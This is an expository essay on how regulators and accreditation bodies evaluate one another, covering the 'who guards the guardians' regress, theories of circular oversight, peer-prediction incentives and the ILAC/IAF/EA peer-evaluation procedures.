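# Mutual peer evaluation among regulators and the problem of who oversees the overseers

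## The oversight regress and the proposal to arrange overseers in a circle

In mutual peer evaluation, regulators, auditors or other supervisory bodies assess one another instead of answering to an authority above them. Staff from one body visit another of the same kind and rank, examine how it works and write a report, and their own office is later reviewed in the same way. Many of these bodies call the practice peer review. It is one response to the problem of who oversees the overseers, which arises wherever people rely on someone else's inspection.

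When a laboratory tests whether a child's car seat holds in a crash, parents cannot judge the laboratory's work. They depend, mostly without knowing it, on an accreditation body, an organisation, usually one per country, that attests to the competence of laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. Its assessors look at the laboratory's equipment, records and staff, and grant or withhold accreditation. But a careless accreditation body will approve careless laboratories, so someone has to check the accreditation body too. A ministry might do it, but then someone has to check the ministry. The national audit office, which audits the government's accounts and programmes, could do that, but it also needs a checker. This endless need for another checker is the oversight regress.

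The question often used to sum up the problem, "who will guard the guardians?", comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who was writing about the guards that husbands post over their wives. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) compared the line with a passage in Plato's *Republic* where Glaucon tells Socrates that it is absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thought any newspaper reader could see that it is not absurd. His worry about an endless chain of guardians was practical. The supply of guardians is finite, and even if each one watches several others, the capacity for guarding may run out.

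### Three ways for a chain to go

Greek sceptics had found the same structure in arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* describes only three possible outcomes when someone keeps asking for the grounds of a claim: the chain of grounds continues for ever, stops at something unsupported, or returns to the original claim. Sextus, who recorded the scheme, suspended judgement in all three cases.

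No government can build an endless chain of inspectors, so it must either leave the last inspector unchecked or arrange the inspectors in a circle.

Hurwicz described several stopping points that seem to work. In each, the chain of oversight ends at people who have their own reasons to behave well, or at least to catch those who do not. Voters can act as guardians above all the others, because they suffer when officials enforce the law badly and can vote the supervisors out. Some officials have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to restrain those below them. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they were rare but real. Officials can also restrain others out of self-interest. In one agency he described, members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials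 broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which helped their careers.

These remedies apply only weakly to technical supervision. Few voters could name their country's accreditation body, let alone vote on its conduct, and exposing a bad laboratory assessor rarely launches a political career. The remaining option is a circle, which Hurwicz also sketched. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so three people are enough to ensure that everyone is watched. But Hurwicz attached the condition that the circle succeeds if "watching" means success in making the watched person behave truthfully, which assumes much of what the circle is meant to achieve.

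Suppose that guard 1 steals from the treasure and pays guard 2 to keep quiet. Guard 3 should expose guard 2, but guard 1 reports on guard 3 and can retaliate. The economist Bruno Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that Hurwicz's circle seems open to collusion, not least because the monitors have indirect control over their own monitors. He added that in practice the people being monitored rarely monitor their own monitors, even indirectly. (His own theorem concerns open chains, in which each monitor is watched by a new one.) Peer discipline can also sustain collusion. Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, modelled a colluding group whose members punish peers who break the agreement, so their close watch on one another does not benefit outsiders.

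Still, a circle of inspectors can produce new information, which a circular argument cannot, because an inspector who opens another agency's files may find something that nobody outside that agency knew. Whether this happens depends on what the inspectors are able to notice and whether they have reason to report it, and arranging them in a circle guarantees neither.

### The circle of guardians

John Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation and criminal justice at the Australian National University, has made the fullest argument for arranging overseers in a circle. He came to it through restorative justice, a practice in which an offender, the victim, their families and others with a stake in a crime meet to work out how to repair the harm. Critics asked who oversees these meetings, which seem to answer to nobody, whereas a court answers to a higher court and applies laws that a parliament has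 passed.

Braithwaite, in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, replied that the hierarchy has the worse problem. In a hierarchy of *n* guardians, numbered from the bottom up, each guardian oversees the one below. If guardian *n* is corrupt, the only cure is to add guardian *n* + 1, and if that one is also corrupt, the system needs yet another, which creates the regress. He considered corruption at the top a real possibility, writing that police departments and whole states are like fish in that "they rot from the head down".

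If the same guardians are arranged in a circle, each can check every other. None is at the top, so nobody has to add guardian *n* + 1. If a restorative justice meeting abuses its power, a prosecutor can step in. If the prosecutor is the abuser, a court, the media or a human rights organisation can act, or another restorative justice meeting can complain to an ombudsman.

Braithwaite's circle is denser than Hurwicz's ring. Each guard in the ring has one watcher, while each guardian in the circle can be watched by every other member. With ten bodies, the ring has ten relations of oversight and the full circle has ninety. A wrongdoer in the full circle who has silenced one watcher still faces eight others. But the members have to do all that watching, or at least be ready to.

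The argument shows that overseers can be arranged so that each can be checked by the others, but not that they will do the checking. If all the members are corrupt, or all mistaken in the same way, the circle is useless even though every guardian is guarded. Its value therefore depends heavily on who the members are, and on this point readers who take only the picture of the circle from Braithwaite miss two things he took care to include.

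The guardians in the circle differ in kind. A prosecutor, a judge, a newspaper editor and a human rights campaigner are paid by different sources, have different careers to protect and look at different evidence. An editor may gain readers by exposing a prosecutor whom a fellow prosecutor would rather leave alone. They would all overlook the same abuse only if several unrelated things went wrong at once. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, Braithwaite (2005) gave a longer, similarly mixed list of possible members: audit offices, ombudsmen, appeal courts, public service commissions, self-regulatory organisations, ministers and non-governmental organisations. He wrote that each member needs enough autonomy that the others cannot dominate it, and enough capacity to check their abuses. He conceded that poorer countries have fewer bodies able to play these parts.

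Braithwaite showed the same preference for mixture in his later book, *Regulatory Capitalism* (2008), where he proposed using the strengths of restorative justice to cover the faults of litigation, and vice versa. This reasoning works only if the two have different faults, so there would be little to gain from pairing one court with another just like it.

Braithwaite also warned that people who deliberate face to face are prone to groupthink, the tendency of a close group to settle into agreement at the expense of judgement. He therefore wanted a "prudent mix" of accountability inside the circle and accountability to a separate source of power outside it. To get both, he arranged circles at two levels. At the lower level, people inside each institution, such as a parliament, court, regulatory agency or restorative justice meeting, argue with one another and give reasons. At the upper level,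 those institutions form a circle of their own, in which each checks the others from outside.

An association of regulators that review one another is hard to place in this scheme. Its members are institutions, as in the upper circle, but the people who meet are colleagues who share a profession and will see each other again next year, so the association can be expected to notice roughly what a lower circle would. By his own reasoning, it would need courts, legislatures or campaigners around it before anyone could say that the regress had ended. His text is therefore poor support for a closed circle, in which members review one another and nobody outside reviews the group.

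He also proposed widening circles that fail. When Australian business regulators met a company's staff and made no progress, he thought they should call another meeting and invite the boss, and if the boss was worse, the boss's superior. One regulator went all the way to the chairman of the board, who proved open to shame, dismissed the chief executive and agreed to generous compensation for the victims. But this widening followed the company's chain of command, and the chairman had the power to fire people, so the circle succeeded partly because of a hierarchy.

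### Harsh and lenient outcomes

For *Accountability in restorative justice* (2003), Declan Roche surveyed 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries. According to Braithwaite, Roche compared vertical accountability, which runs up to prosecutors and courts, with horizontal accountability, which the participants in a meeting owe to one another, and found that both were useful but horizontal accountability was more so.

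Participants in a restorative meeting can challenge one another immediately. If an offender offers an apology and a small payment, somebody can say that this is not enough, and the offender has to answer while everyone is still in the room. The meeting also lets people speak who would have no voice elsewhere. A mother who believes that the police bullied her son into a confession can say so to the officer's face. In court she could speak only if a lawyer called her as a witness, and then only about her son's conduct, not the officer's. Braithwaite also cites a Canadian review of 32 evaluations, which found that offenders completed restorative agreements more often than comparison groups complied with the orders or agreements made in their cases. That result concerns whether offenders keep their promises, so it only indirectly supports the claim that participants keep one another's power in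 check.

Roche reports the finding most relevant to peer evaluation in a footnote. Horizontal accountability, within the meeting, more often led people to step in against outcomes that were too harsh, while vertical accountability, through prosecutors and courts, more often led them to step in against outcomes that were too lenient.

Regulators who review one another are more likely to be too lenient than too severe. The reviewer meets the people who would suffer from a severe report, may well like them, and knows that a team from their office or a similar one will later review the reviewer's own. The people who would suffer from a lenient report, such as parents with a faulty car seat, passengers or patients, are absent. Roche's meetings had more protection against leniency, since the victim normally attends a restorative justice meeting and, according to Braithwaite, victim and offender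 can each veto the result. Even with the injured party present, corrections of leniency came more often from above. Visiting regulators meet without the injured party, which gives some reason to expect the gap to be wider there.

The inference needs care because Roche studied offenders, victims and their families, and his "horizontal" accountability runs between individuals in one room. Braithwaite notes that other writers use the word for the accountability of one institution to a parallel institution. A lenient sentence also differs from a lenient inspection report. The research still suggests that, among regulators too, people correct errors that hurt someone present, while errors that hurt absent people tend to need a check from outside.

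### Guardians of the same kind and of different kinds

Pettit (2020), in *A republican dispersion of powers*, an essay in Braithwaite's honour, traces the idea of a mixed constitution from the Roman Republic onwards. One of its devices separates unlike powers, as when judges are independent of lawmakers. Another shares a single power among several holders, as when two consuls headed the Roman executive. The idea that equals in the same office can restrain each other therefore has a respectable history. But the consuls were also restrained by elections, one-year terms, the assemblies and the Senate.

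A circle of guardians of the same kind has advantages over a mixed one. When the work is technical, the people best able to find mistakes are often those who do the same work in another country. An assessor from another accreditation body can tell whether a laboratory assessor understood the uncertainty in a crash measurement, whereas an editor cannot. A court may strike down a nuclear regulator's decision for a procedural error without knowing whether the engineering behind it was sound. Peer bodies in different countries also meet Braithwaite's condition of autonomy fairly well, because they seldom have any power over one another.

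Regulators who share methods or training lack the difference in outlook that made the proposed circle convincing. They can have the same blind spot, which no member of the circle would notice. Adding members does not help much, because a tenth regulator with the same checklist would probably miss what the other nine missed. In the same way, ten people who heard about an accident from one neighbour are less useful as witnesses than ten who saw it from different windows.

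Overseers may also lack a motive to find fault, depending on the circumstances. Drawing on work by Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel, Braithwaite describes firms and agencies in which work groups look for flaws in the output of competing groups to show that their own is better. These groups act as guardians too, and rivalry makes them more alert to flaws. National regulators mostly have their own territories and do not compete for them. A regulator that embarrasses a foreign colleague gains no business and may face retaliation at the next visit.

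When the members of a circle are too alike, an outside check can compensate by supplying evidence or judgement that does not come from them. This check can come from a court, a legislature, a market whose buyers stop trusting a certificate, or a physical measurement whose result does not depend on anyone's preferences. Bodies that have adopted mutual evaluation, including accreditation bodies, national audit offices and nuclear regulators, have mostly built circles of similar guardians, and they differ greatly in how much outside checking they allow.

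## What a circle of reviewers can and cannot guarantee

Any organisation that reviews all its members must contain a circle of reviewers, so a reformer can only choose how wide to make it. In *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, Bendor and Swistak (2024) prove this and work out how wide the circle has to be before nobody escapes review. They represent an organisation as a diagram in which each dot is a member and an arrow from Ann to Ben means that Ann reviews Ben's performance. Ben may also review Ann, and he may have several reviewers, but nobody reviews himself, and every part of the diagram is connected to the rest.

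### Following the arrows

Their Theorem 1 states that no finite organisation can give every member a reviewer and also avoid cycles, where a cycle is a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. Starting from any member, we can ask who reviews her, then who reviews that reviewer, and so on. Each question always has an answer because everyone has a reviewer. Since the organisation is finite, a name must eventually repeat (in a group of ten, by the eleventh name at the latest), and the stretch between its two appearances is a cycle. Only an infinite organisation could avoid this, with member 2 reviewing member 1, member 3 reviewing member 2 and so on without end, which is the oversight regress.

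Bendor and Swistak point out that monarchies claimed another way to avoid a cycle of reviewers. If the king answers to God, and God is perfect and needs no reviewer, then every imperfect person has a reviewer and there is no cycle. A secular society cannot rely on this solution.

However, even a very small cycle satisfies the theorem. In Bendor and Swistak's example, Caesar reviews Pompey, Pompey reviews Crassus and Crassus reviews Caesar. Nobody outside the group reviews any of the three, so they can collude against everyone below them. Bendor and Swistak call such a group an oligarchy, which they define as the smallest group of two or more people who between them review everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, while no outsider reviews any of them. The word "smallest" excludes people who help the group but review none of its members. If two brothers own a farm and review each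 other, for example, the supervisor they hire to help run it is not an oligarch, because he reviews neither brother.

By Theorem 2, an organisation has no oligarchy and no single unreviewed ruler if and only if a path of arrows leads from every member to every other member.

Suppose we collect one member, say the chief of police, everyone who reviews him, everyone who reviews those reviewers, and so on until there is nobody left to add. No outsider reviews anyone in this set, because anyone who did would already be in it. So if the set leaves out even one person, it contains a ruler or ruling group whom no outsider reviews. If the organisation has no such ruler or group, the set must include everyone, so a chain of reviews leads from every other member to the chief. The same argument works for any other member.

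Bendor and Swistak consider these two-way paths the essence of democracy. Officials review those below them in a hierarchy, and elections complete the circle by letting the people at the bottom review those at the top.

### A ring of four

Suppose that four accreditation bodies assess laboratories whose results the public relies on. The bodies form a ring in which A reviews B, B reviews C, C reviews D and D reviews A. Each body has a reviewer, as Theorem 1 allows, but like Caesar, Pompey and Crassus, the four have no reviewer outside their group. Laboratories, shoppers, ministers and courts all live with the ring's decisions, but none of them reviews it.

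More reviewing inside the ring does not change this. If each of the four bodies reviewed the other three, as in Braithwaite's denser circle, there would be twelve reviews instead of four, but all of them would still be between members of the ring.

Adding one reviewer from outside the ring makes a large formal difference. Suppose a parliamentary committee reviews A, including how well A reviews B. A path of review then runs from the committee through A to B, C and D. If citizens elect the committee, that path starts with the people who use the car seats the laboratories test, and the whole ring is accountable to them.

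The practical difference may be much smaller. The committee can learn about D only through C, B and A, any of which may have been careless or lenient. Bendor and Swistak's diagrams do not record how often reviews happen or how good they are. The two acknowledge that the US Congress can impeach Supreme Court justices but rarely does, whereas career officials face regular appraisal, and that both count as arrows. In a real ring, national bodies usually also answer to their own governments, so arrows may enter at several points. But a ministry that examines only the budget adds an arrow without adding much oversight of the technical work.

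### Experts and amateurs

The members of the parliamentary committee will probably know little about crash measurements. Bendor and Swistak use the term "Weberian tension", after the sociologist Max Weber, for any case where the person under review has a specialty that the reviewer lacks. If every member of an organisation has exactly one specialty, the organisation can avoid such tensions only if all members have the same one. Otherwise, because the diagram of who reviews whom connects all the members, at least one of them must review someone with a different specialty.

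People with several specialties do not solve the problem. A chief executive who reviews everyone below her, directly or indirectly, can avoid it only if she has mastered everything any of them knows. Bendor and Swistak estimate that top expertise takes about ten years to acquire, so a person could master at most five fields in a fifty-year working life.

Their Theorem 6 bears most directly on peer evaluation. It concerns organisations whose specialists fall into several classes and where nobody has mastered all the specialties. Such an organisation is always an oligarchy if it lets only qualified people review each specialist, so it cannot have both purely expert review and review of every group. A closed circle of regulators gets expert review but leaves the group unreviewed. Opening the circle lets amateurs in, and the regulators may complain, as generals do about civilian control, that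 these outsiders do not understand the work. They may be right, but that does not justify closing the circle again, because every way of holding experts to account in a society with many specialties has this defect somewhere.

Amateurs can judge some experts more easily than others. Bendor and Swistak call a tension "easy" when good information about performance exists and "hard" when it does not. They think the director of a veterans' hospital is easier to review than the US Secretary of State. A politician who doesn't understand a chemist's method can still understand that the laboratory reported 12 when the right answer was 10.

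### Rewards for agreement

Assigning a reviewer to each regulator does not ensure that the reviewer will look carefully or report honestly what she found. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to motivate honest reviewing when nobody knows the right answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) discusses people who rate products online or referee academic papers. It considers setting reviewers over the reviewers, as the news site Slashdot did when it let some users rate other users' ratings, but objects that this "merely pushes the problem of motivating effort and honest reporting up one level". Its alternative, peer prediction, bases each reviewer's reward on a comparison between her report and a colleague's.

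The simplest scheme would pay two reviewers whenever they agree, and Miller and colleagues show why it fails. Suppose that half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product makes a favourable impression on 85% of reviewers, and a poor product does so on 45%. A reviewer with an unfavourable impression suspects that the product is poor, but still sees a 54% chance that the next reviewer will have a favourable impression. If she wants to match that reviewer, she will report a favourable impression herself.

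Peer prediction therefore rewards good forecasts. A central office turns a reviewer's report into a forecast of her colleague's report, then scores the forecast against what the colleague actually reports. The scoring rule gives her the best average score when the forecast reflects what she believes. Under one standard rule, an honest unfavourable report scores an average of −0.69 points and a false favourable one −0.75. Honest reporting is what game theory calls an equilibrium, meaning that if her colleague is honest, a reviewer cannot raise her average score by lying.

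Unfortunately, honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of a plumber whose customers think there is an 80% chance that he is good. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Two customers report separately. Each receives $1.54 if both report good work, $2.62 if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree.

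| What the customer saw | What she reports | Average payment if the other customer is honest | Payment if the other customer always reports good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | Good | $1.34 | $1.54 |
| Good work | Bad | $0.34 | $0 |
| Bad work | Good | $0.60 | $1.54 |
| Bad work | Bad | $1.60 | $0 |

If the other customer is honest, the truth pays a dollar more than a lie, whatever the plumber did. But if the other customer always reports good work, the only sensible reply is to do the same. "Always pass" is therefore an equilibrium too, and it pays each customer a certain $1.54, whereas honesty pays about $1.40 on average. ("Always fail" would pay even more, $2.62, but regulators who failed every colleague would soon have no circle left.)

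Jurca and Faltings found a partial remedy for collusion among reviewers. They compare each report with at least four others and pay the most when it matches all but one of them, since even an excellent service sometimes goes wrong. Unanimous praise therefore earns less than a realistic mix of opinions. They accept that no such scheme can work if all the reviewers collude and can compensate one another. Regulators who take turns inspecting each other are well placed to do that, because they can return a favour at the next visit.

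Miller and colleagues suggest several defences against collusion. The office can fund every payment from the other reviewers' scores, so that the reviewers cannot all gain by colluding. It can also draw the pairs at random only after the reports are in, or look for suspicious patterns and send in an outside expert.

If ten reviewers report in turn and the office scores each against the next, the tenth has nobody after her and so no reason to be honest. That removes the ninth's reason, then the eighth's, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues prevent this by scoring the last three in a ring, 8 against 9, 9 against 10 and 10 against 8, and keeping all three reports secret until the last one arrives. The ring ends the regress only in the sense that honest reviewers have no reason to stop being honest, but reviewers who have settled on "always pass" have no reason to change either.

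Experiments have given mixed results. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the first test of peer prediction used a very simple game with participants recruited online, who could see exactly what each combination of reports would earn. They quickly settled on untruthful reports that paid better. Participants who received no reward for honesty were more truthful. Other experimenters have found honest reporting under schemes of this kind, so peer prediction can lead to an untruthful equilibrium but does not always do so.

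Pass-or-fail verdicts make honesty harder to reward. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers reviewers who have finely graded evidence but only two possible reports. Schemes that reward honesty when there are only two kinds of evidence generally fail in this setting, because a reviewer whose evidence is near the threshold may gain by reporting the verdict it doesn't support. Assessors probably argue most about these borderline cases.

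### Occasional checks against the truth

Reviewers can agree with one another without evaluating the work carefully, even if they don't collude. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who mark one another's essays. A student can judge an essay's quality by reading it, or can glance at its length and spelling mistakes with almost no effort. Students who all mark by length will nearly always agree, whereas careful readers sometimes differ. A scheme that uses only the marks cannot distinguish the two groups, and if it rewards agreement, it may reward the students who mark by length more than the careful readers.

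Gao and colleagues studied schemes that pay reviewers only on the basis of their reports, work for three or more reviewers and need no advance knowledge of how the reviewers' evidence is distributed. They proved that every such scheme will, in some circumstances, leave every reviewer better off reporting easily obtained evidence than doing the work. The theorem does not apply to Miller and colleagues' scheme, which does need that advance knowledge, but Gao and colleagues think nobody running such a scheme could realistically have it.

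Regulators have plenty of easily checked evidence to agree on. An assessor can see in minutes that a laboratory's manual is up to date and its forms are signed, without finding out whether its measurements are right. Students in a large class might struggle to settle on one superficial feature to grade by, but *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later version of the argument, points out that they could reach similar marks by combining several. Regulators who share a checklist would find it even easier to reach similar marks.

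The remedy in the classroom is a teaching assistant who re-marks a few essays chosen at random. When the assistant has marked an essay, the student's score depends on how close her mark came to the assistant's. Otherwise she receives a fixed score. She will read the essays if

*p* × *g* ≥ *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a check, *g* is what careful reading adds to her score when a check happens, and *c* is the cost of reading. If reading costs 1 point and adds 10 when the assistant checks, a 10% chance of a check is enough. What her classmates do makes no difference.

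Gao and colleagues compared this simple scheme, which ignores her classmates' marks on the other 90% of essays, with schemes that add a reward for agreement on those essays. They found that none of the peer-prediction schemes they examined could work with fewer checks. The reward for agreement discourages students in a lazy group from marking carefully. Suppose her classmates all mark by length, and she loses 4 points on an unchecked essay if she marks differently. The prospect of a check must now outweigh that loss as well as the effort, so the chance of a check must rise from 10% to about 36%.

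This is the strongest formal evidence in favour of outside checks, but it depends on a trustworthy assistant. The assistant's marks may be imprecise, but they must be unbiased, and somebody has to pick the assistant. Designers have also improved peer prediction since. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls the argument a potentially very strong critique wherever reviewers can get evidence with little effort, and describes a newer scheme that rewards diligent reviewers for predicting what careless ones will report.

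Checking a few reviewers can also be enough to keep the rest honest. Gao and colleagues describe a design by Luca de Alfaro and others that places students in layers. A teaching assistant checks only the top layer, and the students below are scored against their peers. If the top layer has enough incentive to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium in every layer. A closed circle of reviewers has no top layer for an assistant to check.

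### Beliefs that fit together

A similar difficulty arises in the theory of knowledge. Coherentists answer the sceptic's demand for endless reasons by holding that beliefs can support one another, so a belief is justified when it belongs to a coherent set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a man called John. He was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he paid a large sum into his bank the next day. The claims support one another, but John may still be innocent.

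Critics raise two objections. The isolation objection is that how well beliefs fit together depends only on the beliefs themselves, so a good fit gives no assurance that they match the world. The alternative systems objection is that incompatible sets of beliefs can be equally coherent. For example, evidence that suggests John robbed a bank may fit equally well with an innocent explanation in which he lives next door to the bank, shoots for sport and has just sold his car.

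Most coherentists have replied by giving special status to beliefs close to experience. If several observations each have a little credibility apart from their agreement, that agreement can make them much more credible, just as a court may accept a story from several witnesses that it would not accept from any one of them.

Regulators who visit one another make observations, so their reviews have a better basis than if they only exchanged opinions. But the value of their agreement depends on whether they could have disagreed, and if they share a blind spot, they will all miss the faults it hides.

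### A calculation with a shared blind spot

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each reviewer catches 80% of faults and that their misses are independent, so that one reviewer missing a fault does not make the next more likely to miss it. The probability that three reviewers all miss a fault is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Suppose that 10% of faults lie in a shared blind spot where no reviewer would notice them, and that each of the three reviewers still independently catches 80% of the rest. Together they would miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or about 10.7%, of all faults.

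| Number of reviewers | Faults missed, no blind spot | Faults missed, 10% in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

With the blind spot, three reviewers miss more than thirteen times as many faults as expected under the independence assumption, and adding reviewers cannot bring the share of missed faults below 10%. Measuring how often the reviewers confirm one another would not reveal the problem, because they agree perfectly about the faults that none of them can see, and a peer-prediction scheme would reward them for that agreement.

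Adding an outsider of modest ability reduces missed faults far more than adding another colleague. If a fourth reviewer with different training joins the three and catches only half of all faults, including half of those in the blind spot, the share that all four miss falls from 10.7% to about 5.4%. This somewhat eases Bendor and Swistak's dilemma, since a less expert reviewer can be worth having because she notices faults that the experts miss.

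People don't know the size of their own blind spots and can estimate it only from faults that came to light some other way, such as through an accident or a measurement.

### Can reputation keep a circle honest?

So far we have assumed that reviewers meet only once, but regulators deal with one another for decades. They also often share a reputation. If buyers cannot tell one country's certificates from another's, a scandal in one country lowers the value of every country's certificates, so each member has some reason to want the others to be strict. If members can also expel a colleague, they can punish one another without a higher authority.

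A simple model shows when this works. Suppose that a lenient report saves a regulator *c* in trouble today, that membership is worth *v* a year to it, and that it counts a benefit next year as *d* times the same benefit now. If its colleagues discover the leniency with probability *q* and expel it for good from next year, strictness pays when

*c* ≤ *q* × *dv* / (1 − *d*).

With *c* = 5, *v* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, future membership is worth 18 today, and strictness is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least 28%. The calculation does not involve an outsider, so a circle of equals can discipline itself if its members value the future, expect to be found out and believe that expulsion will follow.

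*Guarding the guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017) models a related effect in politics, in which sharing power restrains rulers even though nobody stands above them. Rulers who share power more widely than they would like can commit themselves to laws they would otherwise break later, because more people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it. But the rulers in the model also face the threat of rebellion from outside the group in power, and the people who defend the order are the ones who profit from it. Regulators who profit from mutual recognition would likewise have good reason to defend it, whether or not the certificates deserved trust.

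The argument from repeated dealings fails when discovery is unlikely. If reviewers share a blind spot, *q*, the chance that a colleague discovers the lapse, is zero, however valuable membership is. The argument also fails when members cannot credibly threaten expulsion, for instance because they depend on trade with the offending country. It can also fail because officials move on. An inspector who will retire in two years may care little about her agency's standing ten years from now.

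A shared reputation also tempts each member to leave harsh reports to somebody else, because the reviewer who writes one bears all the unpleasantness while the benefit spreads to every member. Once a fault exists, the members can protect their common name by correcting it or by keeping quiet about it, and keeping quiet is easier if outsiders rarely find out. The members can then exclude a colleague who talks, much as Levine and Modica's colluders punish anyone who deviates from their agreement. Repeated dealings can sustain either a strict circle or a lenient one, depending largely on what outsiders can see and do.

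### Four questions for the cases

Real arrangements differ in ways that these arguments make important, and four questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Who chooses the reviewers? A body that picks its own, or knows whose turn comes next, can trade favours. It matters too whether all the reviewers come from the same profession.
2. What outside check exists? Even a rare one can change behaviour if nobody can predict where it will fall.
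3. Who can read the report? A legislature or a newspaper cannot act on a finding that stays among colleagues, and buyers cannot withdraw their trust from a body whose faults they never hear about.
4. What follows a bad report? The consequence may be expulsion, a repeat visit, a loss of business or nothing at all, and members who expect nothing have little reason to fear an honest reviewer.

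## Accreditation bodies that evaluate one another

Every four years, a team from accreditation bodies in other countries visits the body that approved the car-seat laboratory, usually for a week, to read its files and watch its assessors at work. If its fellow members are satisfied, it remains in a mutual recognition arrangement, whose signatories treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A customer abroad can then rely on the laboratory's crash test without paying for another.

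Two associations built this system. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certifiers, which attest that a product, a person's skills or a company's management meets a standard. Their members approved joint rules for peer evaluation in 2004 and have revised them several times since. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the work of both associations on 1 January 2026.

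Global ACI leaves most evaluations to regional groups of accreditation bodies, such as those for Africa, the Americas and Asia-Pacific. The European group, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), has 47 members, 44 of them signatories. They include bodies from non-EU countries such as Britain, Türkiye and Tunisia.

### One evaluation from start to finish

IAF and ILAC published A2, the newest rules for evaluating an accreditation body, in September 2025 (IAF/ILAC, 2025). The rules are mandatory from March 2027, but EA already follows much the same steps.

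The body under evaluation first completes a detailed self-assessment and submits it with its other documents at least three months before the visit. A new applicant must also have carried out at least one accreditation procedure in every field it wants the arrangement to cover, so that the evaluators have work to examine.

A small committee of members chooses the team from a register of qualified evaluators, nearly all of whom work for other accreditation bodies. The standard team is a leader and one evaluator for each field, such as testing, calibration or inspection. The committee should draw evaluators from as many bodies as it can, preferably with no more than two from any one country, and the body being evaluated may object to its choices. The committee can send a larger team or plan a longer visit if the body looks risky, for instance because many staff have left, the number of laboratories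 it accredits has jumped, or it was slow to correct faults last time.

In the office, the evaluators read a sample of files from every field. Each file should show who assessed a laboratory, what they found and how the body reached its decision. IAF and ILAC particularly emphasize whether the assessors had the right expertise. If a textiles specialist had assessed the crash laboratory, the file would show this even if the forms were neat.

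The evaluators then accompany the body's assessors to watch live assessments, which accreditors call witnessing. At the car-seat laboratory, an evaluator might watch an assessor question a technician about the sensors in a crash-test dummy, to judge whether the assessor asks the right questions and notices a wrong answer. The team normally witnesses at least one assessment in each field. If the risk seems low, it may skip some fields, but it must cover at least half of them at every re-evaluation and all of them over two consecutive re-evaluations. With certifiers, the team should watch only the assessment at the certifier's office, so it doesn't see how the certifier's auditors behave in a client's factory.

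Before leaving, the team presents a draft report listing its findings. A finding that the body has broken a requirement is called a non-conformity. The body must work out what caused each one and how far it extends, correct it and send evidence. The evaluators decide whether the response is good enough, and if it isn't, the discussion continues.

The team leader sends the committee the final report, the evaluated body's answers and the team's recommendation. A review group of people who took no part in the visit checks the report and how the team carried out the evaluation, asks about anything unclear and writes a summary with its own recommendation. A decision-making group then votes. In EA, this group is a council on which every signatory has a vote, but staff of the evaluated body and members of the visiting team may not take part in the decision.

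The council can approve the body for another four years, approve it with conditions such as an earlier return visit, or postpone the decision until it sees evidence of improvement. It can also suspend the body for up to six months or remove it from the arrangement, entirely or in certain fields. A suspended body may have to stop issuing accreditations that carry the arrangement's mark and tell all its laboratories why, but it has the right to appeal first.

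### Evaluating a whole region

Regional groups' evaluations also have to be checked, because a lax region could admit lax members. Under a companion set of rules known as A1 (IAF/ILAC, 2023), a team from other regions checks at least every four years that each group runs its evaluations properly.

For a re-evaluation, the visitors spend about two days at the region's secretariat, observe at least two of its evaluations and follow how its members reach a decision. When an evaluation includes witnessing, a visitor from the Asia-Pacific group may watch a European evaluator who is watching a German assessor examine a laboratory.

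Two observed evaluations would be a small sample, one in thirty of the 60 that EA carried out from 2022 to 2025. The visitors also choose them in consultation with the region, and the evaluators know that they are being watched. Observation therefore disciplines evaluators less than the random spot checks that Gao and colleagues described.

A region's members cannot vote on its recognition. Losing recognition could have severe consequences for them, since an accreditation body in a recognised region owes its place in the global arrangement to that recognition. But this severity makes withdrawal hard to use as a threat. If Global ACI withdrew recognition from EA, it would have to take over the re-evaluation of 44 signatories, which together had more than 35,000 accreditations in 2025. Suspension is milder, because a suspended region's existing signatories keep their status.

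The regions also depend on one another for evaluators. According to its *MLA Report 2025*, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) agreed to provide a team leader from Portugal for the evaluation of the Inter-American group, and team members from Portugal, Türkiye and Denmark for those of the Asia-Pacific, African and southern African groups. EA's own re-evaluation was due in the second half of 2026, and its evaluators may come from regions that EA will have helped evaluate.

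### Who evaluates Global ACI?

A1 contains no procedure for evaluating IAF or ILAC, which Global ACI has replaced, and A2 covers only individual accreditation bodies. Appeals are also decided within the system. If a region contests a decision, two representatives of member organisations and one evaluator, all from outside that region, examine its case, and the signatories then decide it by a final vote.

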